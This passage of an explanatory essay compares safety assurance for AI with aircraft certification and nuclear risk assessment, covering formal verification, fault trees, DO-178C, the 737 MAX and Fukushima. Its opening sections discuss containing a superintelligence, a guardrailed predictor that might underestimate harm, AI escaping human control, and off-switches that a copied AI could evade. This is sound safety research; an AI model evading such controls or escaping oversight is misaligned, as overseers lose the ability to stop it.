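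Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this kind of reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than people. They assume the AI includes a program that can run any other program, on inputs as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating that program, which they conclude is impossible in theory and in practice.

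The conclusion holds for a guard that must correctly judge every possible program. But a guard can instead refuse every program it cannot prove harmless. It will turn away some harmless programs, but it will never let a harmful one through if its proofs are sound. Whether this is useful depends on how many useful programs can pass. seL4 would pass, since Klein and colleagues proved that every call to the kernel finishes, even though no method can determine this for all programs. They could do this because they had designed the kernel to be easy to verify.

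Nobody designs a frontier model this way, because its behaviour comes from training. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argues that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing verification tools. He adds that analyses often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which makes their conclusions irrelevant. Model size is a more serious obstacle than Rice's theorem.

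### Proving things about an AI's effects

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes getting around this obstacle by leaving the model as it is and proving that its outputs are acceptable. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a verifier produces an auditable proof, or an auditable bound on the probability of failure. For an AI that invents medicines, the specification might limit how harmful a molecule may be, and the world model would have to predict what the molecule does in the body.

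The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues resembles the seL4 proof in structure, but its world model has to describe much more than a C program and a chip. They rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide. World models range from a trained simulator that nobody can inspect to one proved consistent with the laws of physics. The verifier scale runs from level 0 to level 10. Standardised tests are at level 2, and strong guarantees start at level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much of the system it has not yet covered.

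When Dalrymple and colleagues made their proposal, small-scale work already existed on some of its parts. In *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of the proposal, describes extracting an addition algorithm from a trained network, rewriting it as ordinary code, and proving that it adds all numbers correctly, including those it had not met in training. He calls this a toy example. A later position paper, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), proposes agents that learn a world model together with a simplified version that a verifier can analyse, and cites methods for measuring the error that the simplification introduces. But Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because errors in observation, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

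### A safety theorem that states its limits

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try instead to prove a property of the training process. They propose an AI that only estimates probabilities. Its developers would train it to match what a fixed body of evidence supports, and would never reward it for what happens after people act on its answers. A separate guardrail would use the predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer that raised the probability of a specified harm too much. The danger is that the predictor could underestimate harm in a coordinated way, so that the guardrail lets its answers through.

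Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of the harm above a set threshold even with the guardrail in place. They sort all possible predictors into bands by how closely they match the target. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. The theorem is

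chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that R and C are small is difficult. The paper argues that R is small because a harm such as escaping human control would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training favors such errors. It also acknowledges that nobody can directly compute either number in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it, so the argument still depends on a negative that is hard to prove.

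Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, people who misuse an honest predictor, inputs designed to manipulate it, or agents that other people build on top of it. Even a predictor that matches the evidence perfectly gives no protection against a hazard the evidence does not reveal. The developers must also choose which harmful event to guard against. The paper calls this "an important and very difficult normative question", and accepts that an answer able to withstand a powerful optimiser would arguably already solve the problem of aligning AI with human intentions.

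### Can anyone specify harm or model the world?

Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that harm is a vague predicate. People disagree about borderline cases, and whether a chatbot's advice harms someone can depend on facts about that person's life. Developers could substitute something easier to measure, but a system that optimises hard for that measure may satisfy it and still cause harm. The seL4 team did not face this problem, because people agree on whether a kernel has crashed.

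The world model attracts even more criticism. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. A verification tool showed that the landing software of NASA's Perseverance rover was free of internal faults, but this could not guarantee the landing. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. Dickson also considers how hard it would be to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless to people. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and in 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell was close to the limit of what researchers could do.

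Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that a world model only moves the problem, because someone must still show that it matches reality. He would rather researchers spent the time listing the threats that concern them and asking directly whether each is a real problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The proof can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it shows to be safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

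(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a model's error rate, ε, is one in a million, a thousand-step plan is safe at least 99.9% of the time, but the guarantee falls to 37% if ε is one in a thousand. This answers the objection that models are imperfect, but it requires an estimate of ε. By the rule of three, supporting a figure of one in a thousand would take about 3,000 independent checks without an error, and an attacker would look for the situations where the model is wrong.

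They also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because a plan needs to work along only one path, while a safety proof has to cover every path the AI might take.

The proponents' best reply is to propose proving narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off-switch, all with proofs. A reader who replied to Dickson similarly argued that checking a DNA order against a narrow question is far easier than simulating a human body. Proving that a synthesiser refuses a fixed list of sequences requires no theory of disease, but the proof does not cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

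The off-switch depends less on such a list. A proof that it cuts power to a chip would hold whatever the AI running there was trying to do, much as the seL4 proof holds whatever calls other programs make to the kernel. The proof would still depend on nobody having tampered with the chip, and it would not cover a copy of the AI running elsewhere.

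## Aircraft certification and the one-in-a-billion failure rate

A proof like the seL4 team's could cover only a fraction of a passenger aircraft, because too many of its parts wear out and too many people operate and repair it. Regulators instead accept a claim that each dangerous failure will happen no more often than a set limit. For the worst failures, the limit is about one per billion flight hours.

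The American rule, section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309), covers the systems of large passenger aircraft, such as flight controls, hydraulics and electronics. It requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts a number on this phrase in its guidance. The current version, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply, and manufacturers may propose others.

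Manufacturers begin by listing what each system does and asking what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. They call each bad outcome a failure condition and rate its severity. The rating determines how rare the condition must be.

| Rating | Typical effect | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | 10⁻³ |
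| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ |

An "extremely improbable" condition is possible but is not expected to occur during the combined working life of all aircraft of a type. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

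### Where the figure comes from

British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde and the aircraft that followed it. In the 1960s they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Systems could therefore cause at most one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that every hazard on an aircraft added up to less than this was impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

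10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The FAA adopted this figure in 1982 and has kept it. It was derived from the risk that passengers were already taking and an assumption that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. An aircraft with 500 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have five times the total rate allotted to systems. The FAA says that the figures are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

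The rules also require that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely. Engineers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, and design the aircraft to survive it. The earlier American rule, which LegalFix's *§ 25.1309* reproduces, required only that catastrophic failure conditions be extremely improbable. The single-failure principle was only in the guidance until an amendment published in the Federal Register (2024) added it to the rule.

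This requirement protects passengers against errors in estimated failure rates. If engineers believe that a valve fails once in ten billion hours and are wrong by a factor of a thousand, the aircraft should still survive the valve's failure. The FAA allows an exception when any experienced person would agree that a failure simply would not happen, but it does not let manufacturers use probabilities to make that case.

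The FAA doesn't require probability estimates where it cannot make them. For example, it exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the failure-rate rule because evacuations vary so much that it found no sensible way to calculate how often the equipment would fail when needed. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead.

### A worked fault tree

Engineers usually use a fault tree to show that the probability of a catastrophic condition is under the limit. They put the catastrophe at the top and work down through its possible causes until they reach failures of individual parts. Then they list the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the catastrophe. To get its probability, they multiply the probabilities of the failures within each combination and add up the results.

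The FAA gives an example for an aircraft whose average flight lasts 2.5 hours. Failures A1 to A5 happen during the flight. Failures L1 to L5 are latent, meaning that they go unnoticed until the next check and may have been present for many flights. L1, for example, occurs four times per million hours and is checked for every 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already occurred is about 0.000004 × 1,000, or 0.4%.

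| Failures that together cause the catastrophe | Probability per flight |
|---|---|
| A1 and L1 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 4 × 10⁻³ = 10 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A2 and L3 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A4 and L3 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A4 and L5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A2 and A5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ = 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A2, L1 and L2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ × 4 × 10⁻³ × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A3 and L4 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 0.016 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
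| **Total** | **about 22 × 10⁻¹⁰** |

Dividing the total by 2.5 hours gives about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, just under the limit. But the design still breaks the current rule. If a latent failure leaves the aircraft one failure from catastrophe, the probability that it is present must be no more than one in a thousand, and L1's is four in a thousand. Once a latent failure has happened, the failures that would complete the catastrophe must occur no more than about once per 100,000 hours combined, and A2 alone occurs twice that often. Without these limits, an aircraft could meet the overall figure while regularly flying one ordinary failure away from disaster.

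Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that whatever breaks A2, such as a burst pipe, also breaks L3 one time in a hundred. The chance of losing both on a flight then rises from 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ to about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 200 times the limit.

The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to look for shared causes such as fires, leaks, a common power supply, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake twice. If a manufacturer can't show that several failures are independent, the FAA counts them as a single failure, and no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic.

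The calculation also depends on records of how often parts fail. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, a part that fails four times per million hours will fail about 12 times a year across the fleet, which is enough to estimate its rate. The FAA wants manufacturers to use the service history, where it exists, of the same or similar parts in similar conditions. Because these data are imprecise, the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit.

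Engineers calculate a failure rate of one in a billion hours rather than measuring it directly. They measure the rates of much more common failures and multiply them, assuming the failures are independent. This method works only for accidents, because a saboteur can break two parts on the same day. The FAA excludes sabotage from the outside events that manufacturers must consider.

### Why software gets no failure rate

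Software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the beginning, and each one causes an error when a particular input arrives, as *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains. A backup computer running the same program has the same faults, so it will fail on the same inputs. Because flights supply inputs in an unpredictable order, a program still has a failure rate in use, but that rate is difficult to measure.

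By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that a program fails less than once per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. One computer would need about 340,000 years to run that many hours. If the world's airliners together fly about 60 million hours a year, they would need 50 years to reach the same total.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, used a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A program that just met it would run an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure.

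They then looked for ways to shorten the wait, such as fixing each bug as it appears, measuring how quickly the failure rate falls, and extrapolating. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

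Testing finds the most frequent bugs first, so reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In a command and control system described by Littlewood and Strigini, testing for nearly 12 times as long increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. Each fix can also introduce a new bug, and they see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except to run the program for a long time again.

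Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers can make similar mistakes. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 versions of one program each ran on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

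Tests cannot establish that versions of a very reliable program fail independently, because joint failures are too rare to observe. Suppose each version fails once per 100,000 hours, and two fail together once per 10 million hours. Testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably see no joint failure. If they concluded that the versions were independent, they would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

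Faster testing helps some systems. According to Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a month could be tested on enough inputs in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight control program receives ten or more inputs every second, and testers would also have to check each answer.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a later review of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that faster computers now let engineers simulate far more testing than was feasible in the 1990s. The remaining doubts are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

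Littlewood and Strigini note that a complicated machine built entirely from hardware can also have design faults, which ordinary reliability calculations ignore. The fault tree above, for example, covers parts that break but assumes that engineers designed them correctly.

### Grading the development work instead

The FAA accepts that exhaustively testing a complex system may be impossible, so it allows manufacturers to rely instead on "development assurance", which is planned work to find and correct mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished system. The main standard for software is DO-178C, published in 2011 by RTCA, an American standards organisation.

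DO-178C grades software by the worst failure condition it could contribute to. Level A is for catastrophic conditions, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. Level E software has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet. Level A software must meet 71 objectives and level D software 26. At the higher levels, people other than the developer must check more of the work.

Many of these objectives concern links between documents. Developers must show that every requirement leads to some code and that every piece of code serves a requirement. Others concern how thoroughly the tests exercise the program. At level C, tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false.

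Developers of Level A software must also show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program allows reverse thrust if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever. Testers need one case in which both conditions are true, one in which only the first is true, and one in which only the second is true. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but testers can meet this requirement with as few as 11 tests.

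Meeting these objectives does not give engineers a failure rate for the software, and they may not treat a software level as one under the standard. The manufacturer therefore applies the 10⁻⁹ figure to hardware failures and shows that it followed a demanding process for the software.

Critics therefore call it a claim about process, not safety. Littlewood and Strigini summarised DO-178B, the previous version, as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some people called this summary a caricature, but the underlying argument is hard to answer. A team can follow every good practice and still miss a fault, and nobody has systematically measured how often that happens.

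They argue that good practice is instead evidence about how likely a program is to have no dangerous faults at all. It might justify 99% confidence that a program has none, but it does not show that a program with such faults fails less than once in a billion hours.

Defenders of the standard have used Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to support it. Since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹ for software, they say, regulators were right not to ask for a demonstration. They can also point to experience, since the FAA considers the safety its methods have achieved in service acceptable. This is good evidence for aviation's combination of careful development, backup systems, trained pilots and accident investigation. It does not show how much DO-178C contributed, or whether a similar standard would work in an industry without those other safeguards.

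Littlewood and Strigini would prefer regulators to admit the uncertainty. A regulator could set a less strict requirement at first and openly treat the decision to allow a system as a judgement about acceptable risk. It could also refuse to allow the system.

### The 737 MAX

In the workshop slides *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) asks what regulators should make of the fact that expensive analyses concluding that accidents are rare enough "are so often wrong". The best-known recent case is the Boeing 737 MAX. Crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 killed 346 people in total.

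Boeing had given the aircraft new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the plane pointing too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". Manufacturers could let a single failure cause a major condition, and did not have to analyze it in as much detail as a catastrophic one. If Boeing had rated the activation catastrophic, relying on a single sensor would have been unacceptable under the FAA's guidance, whatever the sensor's failure rate.

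The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within a few seconds, pull the nose back up and correct the aircraft's trim. A US congressional investigation later found that in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions by moving the aircraft's tail surface in a simulator, without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. The test pilots therefore never faced the other effects of a bad sensor, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots on the two flights had to work out what was wrong while all of this was happening.

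Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about pilots had been consistent with industry guidelines but wrong. An international panel of regulators found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, never as a complete system for assessment. After its early analysis, Boeing had also greatly increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface.

The software did what its specification required, so better programming would not have prevented the crashes. DO-178C helps developers build what the requirements describe, much as the seL4 proof shows that the code follows its specification. The mistake was misjudging how dangerous a false activation would be, and every later step depended on that judgment.

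Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. Before the FAA let it fly again in November 2020, Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and never pushes harder than pilots can counteract. The FAA also required simulator training for pilots.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law to reform aircraft certification. As the law instructed, the FAA now asks manufacturers to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly. If a safety argument relies on the crew, the manufacturer must check that the crew will recognise the warning and have a reasonable chance of acting in time, and must consider what happens if the crew acts late or not at all. The 2024 amendment that added the single-failure requirement to the rule drew on recommendations that predated the crashes.

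A remaining weakness is that the FAA considers it infeasible to calculate how often crews make mistakes. If specialists judge that the warnings are recognisable and the workload is manageable, the manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly. The fault tree can then include a one-in-a-billion failure probability for the hardware while, in effect, giving pilot error a probability of zero.

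The MAX crashes also test a more optimistic argument about software. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that testing can't demonstrate the failure rates aviation needs. But he argues that a fleet can be safer than its tests show, because other safeguards prevent some failures from becoming accidents and engineers fix faults once they appear. After the first MAX crash, an FAA analysis estimated that about 15 more could follow over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

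### Machine learning in aircraft

Machine learning does not fit DO-178C well. For ordinary software, engineers write requirements and then write code to meet each one. In a trained neural network, nobody can say which requirement a particular weight helps meet. The code that runs the network is mostly repeated multiplication, so a handful of tests can execute every line and reveal almost nothing about whether the network gives good answers.

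The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from systems that continue to learn in service. Manufacturers can assess the first kind before approval, while the second would need continuing checks. The FAA intends to begin with lower-risk uses and learn from them. The roadmap is a plan, and a manufacturer does not earn approval by following it.

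The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed more detailed guidance. A March 2024 concept paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. It proposes "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to data and training. A developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training and test data represent them, and provides evidence that the network will perform as well on new data. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

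These methods don't remove the statistical limit. A million test images without a mistake would still only show that a runway-spotting network errs less than about three times in a million. Engineers can reduce the risk by pairing the network with a simpler conventional system that rejects implausible answers, so that a dangerous error requires both to fail. This works only if they fail independently, and fog might cause a camera and a camera-based check to fail together.

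Learning assurance also requires a description of the conditions in which the system will operate. For a runway detector, this means specifying runway types, distances, weather and lighting, so that an engineer can check whether the test images cover them. Nobody can write a comparable description for a general-purpose chatbot.

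## Nuclear plants, accident probabilities and planned attacks

Nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor will have a serious accident much as aircraft engineers do, by combining the rates of smaller failures. Several reactors have since melted down, so people can compare the estimates with what happened. Nuclear regulators also have to consider deliberate attacks, which the FAA's failure-rate rule leaves out. Accident estimates and attacks both matter for AI models, because nobody has a complete list of the ways the models can fail, and some people try to make them fail.

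### What American law requires

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 requires "adequate protection" of public health and safety but does not define it. Congress left the definition to the regulator, now the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. An article from the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, calls adequate protection a "subjective but mandatory standard". The NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that a plant will not endanger the public before the plant may operate.

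Courts have held that adequate protection does not mean zero risk. In *Citizens for Safe Power v. NRC*, a 1975 case reproduced by Justia, opponents of the Maine Yankee plant accepted that it complied with the regulations but disputed that it could run without endangering anyone. The court let the licence stand because the Atomic Energy Act did not require perfect safety. In 1987 the same court ruled that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires.

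The NRC presumes that a plant that follows its regulations protects the public adequately. It can require more if someone discovers a hazard that it did not foresee when it wrote the regulations.

### Turning a health goal into an accident rate

At first, regulators relied on engineering judgement. They chose a set of serious accidents, such as the bursting of the largest pipe, and required each plant to withstand them. NRC (1995) calls this approach deterministic. Nobody calculated how much risk remained. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC's expert advisory committee pressed for numerical goals, and the commissioners adopted a set of them in 1986.

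Under the first of these health goals, an average person living near a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident that is no more than 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. A similar goal limits deaths from cancer. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal sets a limit of about 5 in 10 million a year.

The risk to a neighbour depends on the weather, the evacuation and where people live, as well as on the plant, so the NRC uses two simpler figures. Core damage, in which the reactor's fuel badly overheats, should happen less than once per 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). A large early release, in which radioactive material escapes before the neighbours can leave, should happen less than once per 100,000 reactor-years.

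The second figure can be checked against the health goal. From a study of a plant in Virginia, NRC analysts estimated that a large early release would give someone living very close to the plant about a 3% chance of a prompt death. The yearly risk is then

10⁻⁵ × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁷,

which is below the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The policy originally suggested a limit of one large release per million reactor-years, without defining "large". The NRC staff spent years trying to define it, but gave up in 1993 after finding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals.

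The commissioners also decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards, so the two figures are benchmarks. A plant whose estimated core damage rate is above one in 10,000 does not automatically lose its licence. But if its owner asks to change how the plant is licensed to run, the NRC expects the change to lower the rate or leave it unchanged.

### The British rule

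British law sets no fixed point at which an operator has done enough. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators treat as the same as making it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under a 1949 court ruling about a miner's death, an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a new pump would prevent an expected £1 million of harm, for example, an operator might have to buy it for £3 million but not for £100 million.

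The two countries also place the burden of proof differently. Once an American plant provides adequate protection, the NRC must usually show that a further improvement would substantially increase safety and justify its cost before requiring it. In a British prosecution, the employer must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

The British rule gives an operator a reason to keep looking for improvements after meeting a numerical target. But an operator can weigh the cost of a precaution only against hazards that somebody has identified.

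### How engineers estimate the rate of core damage

A probabilistic risk assessment starts with an initiating event, something that disturbs normal operation, such as a leak or a power cut. An event tree then branches wherever a safety system could work or fail, and each path ends with the fuel either safe or damaged. Engineers use a fault tree, like those for aircraft, to estimate the probability that each system fails.

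Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel still produces heat, and the plant needs power to keep cooling the fuel. It has two diesel generators, and batteries that can control a steam-driven pump for a few hours. One path through the event tree looks like this, with invented but plausible numbers.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power | 0.03 times a year |
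| Both diesel generators fail | 0.001 |
| Nobody restores power before the batteries run out | 0.1 |
| **Core damage by this path** | **0.03 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 3 × 10⁻⁶ per year** |

If each of two generators fails 2% of the time, the probability that both fail by coincidence is 0.0004. An estimate of 0.001 for both failing therefore includes 0.0006 for shared causes, such as contaminated fuel. Engineers add up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage to get the plant's core damage frequency.

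They also estimate how uncertain the result is. Suppose they are 90% confident that the first and third numbers are right to within a factor of 3, and the second to within a factor of 5. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the combined factor is about 9. This is less than 45, the product of the three factors, because the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The 90% range for this path then runs from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ per year.

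The average over that range is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, above the central estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, because the highest values raise it. The NRC compares averages with its benchmarks, so greater uncertainty counts against a plant even if the central estimate stays the same.

This range covers errors in the numbers that the engineers wrote down. It does not allow for any path that they left out.

### The accidents that nobody listed

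The first full assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analyzed two American plants and estimated that a core would melt about once per 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper limit of about six times that rate. The summary suggested that 100 reactors were about as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 or more people in a single event.

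The NRC then asked a group led by physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group reported in 1978 that the method was sound and the best available, but it couldn't tell whether the accident rates were too high or too low. It was confident that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in those rates. The reviewers criticised the study's data, some of its statistics and its treatment of failures with a shared cause. They also said that no event tree or fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. An analyst can at most give good reasons to think that the omissions are small. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

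An early reactor shows how an omission can happen. In 1961 the Supreme Court upheld a permit to build an experimental reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit. The permit did not allow the reactor to operate until a final report gave reasonable assurance of its safety, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The reactor later received an operating licence. In 1966 a metal plate that engineers had added late in the project as an extra safety measure came loose inside the reactor and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

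Two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened and then stuck open, letting coolant escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators thought it had closed. They believed the reactor contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, but the containment building kept in nearly all of the radioactive material.

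The accident supported one of the study's main findings, that small leaks and human mistakes contribute more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. It also exposed a gap in the study, which had mostly considered operators who failed to do something, whereas these operators had deliberately cut back a safety system that was working. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at a similar plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time, but nobody passed an effective warning to Three Mile Island.

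A single accident could not show that the study's estimate was wrong. American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years, so at the estimated rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, there was a 2% chance of one by then. At the study's upper limit for the rate, the chance was about 11%.

Today the NRC's guidance on uncertainty, NUREG-1855, distinguishes uncertainty about the numbers and about the models from "completeness uncertainty", which comes from what the analysis leaves out. Some omissions are known, as when an analyst has not studied fires or earthquakes. The analyst can put a cautious upper limit on the missing risk, or avoid decisions that depend on it. Other omissions are unknown, and the guidance offers no way to calculate the risk from them.

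To guard against risks that its analyses may have missed, the NRC relies on safety margins, monitoring plants for surprises, and defence in depth, which means having several different barriers so that one mistake does not cause a disaster. The advisory committee made a similar argument in 1980. Because of sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures, it doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than one in 10,000 reactor-years. It therefore proposed a separate limit on large releases after a melt, so that the containment would have to work even if the engineers were wrong about the core.

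Defence in depth is a reasonable response, but nobody can calculate how much protection it gives against an unknown cause. It also fails if one cause can break several barriers.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the diesel generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded the buildings, disabling most of the generators and the equipment that distributed their power, and three reactor cores melted.

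Tsunamis were already among the hazards considered for the plant. Its original design allowed for one about 3 metres high, and its owner, TEPCO, later raised the estimate to about 6 metres. In 2008 a calculation for the company, based on a government earthquake forecast, gave a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO regarded the figure as unproven, asked a civil engineering society to review the method, and built no new defences in the meantime. The 2011 tsunami reached about 14 or 15 metres.

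In the worked example above, both generators failed one time in a thousand. Suppose instead that once in 1,000 years a flood cuts grid power, destroys both generators and prevents repairs. That path alone would cause core damage at a rate of 10⁻³ per year, more than 300 times the rate of the path in the table. An analyst who included tsunamis but underestimated them could be as wrong as one who left them out.

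It is less clear that acting on the 2008 figure would have prevented the accident. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable for damages, partly because the real tsunami was larger than predicted and came from a different direction, so a sea wall based on the prediction would probably not have kept the water out. But waterproof generator rooms or generators on higher ground might have worked whatever direction the wave came from.

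In 2012 the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the fuel if everything else lost power. This precaution does not depend on predicting the cause of the power loss, but the crew must be able to reach the equipment and connect it.

The Fukushima accident also raised the question of whether the safety goals covered every serious harm. Around 150,000 people left their homes, but the 1986 goals cover only deaths. In 2000, NRC staff had recommended against a numerical goal for contaminated land because the effects were too hard to predict. After the accident, the NRC revisited the question and decided to update its cost-benefit guidance without adding a goal.

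### Comparing predictions with the record

In a 2012 study, Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry counted four core melts with major releases in about 14,500 reactor-years worldwide, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima. They rounded the resulting rate of one per 3,625 reactor-years down to one per 5,000. The physicist Suvrat Raju argued in 2016 that the record ruled out the industry's predictions with very high confidence, even allowing for differences in safety between countries and periods.

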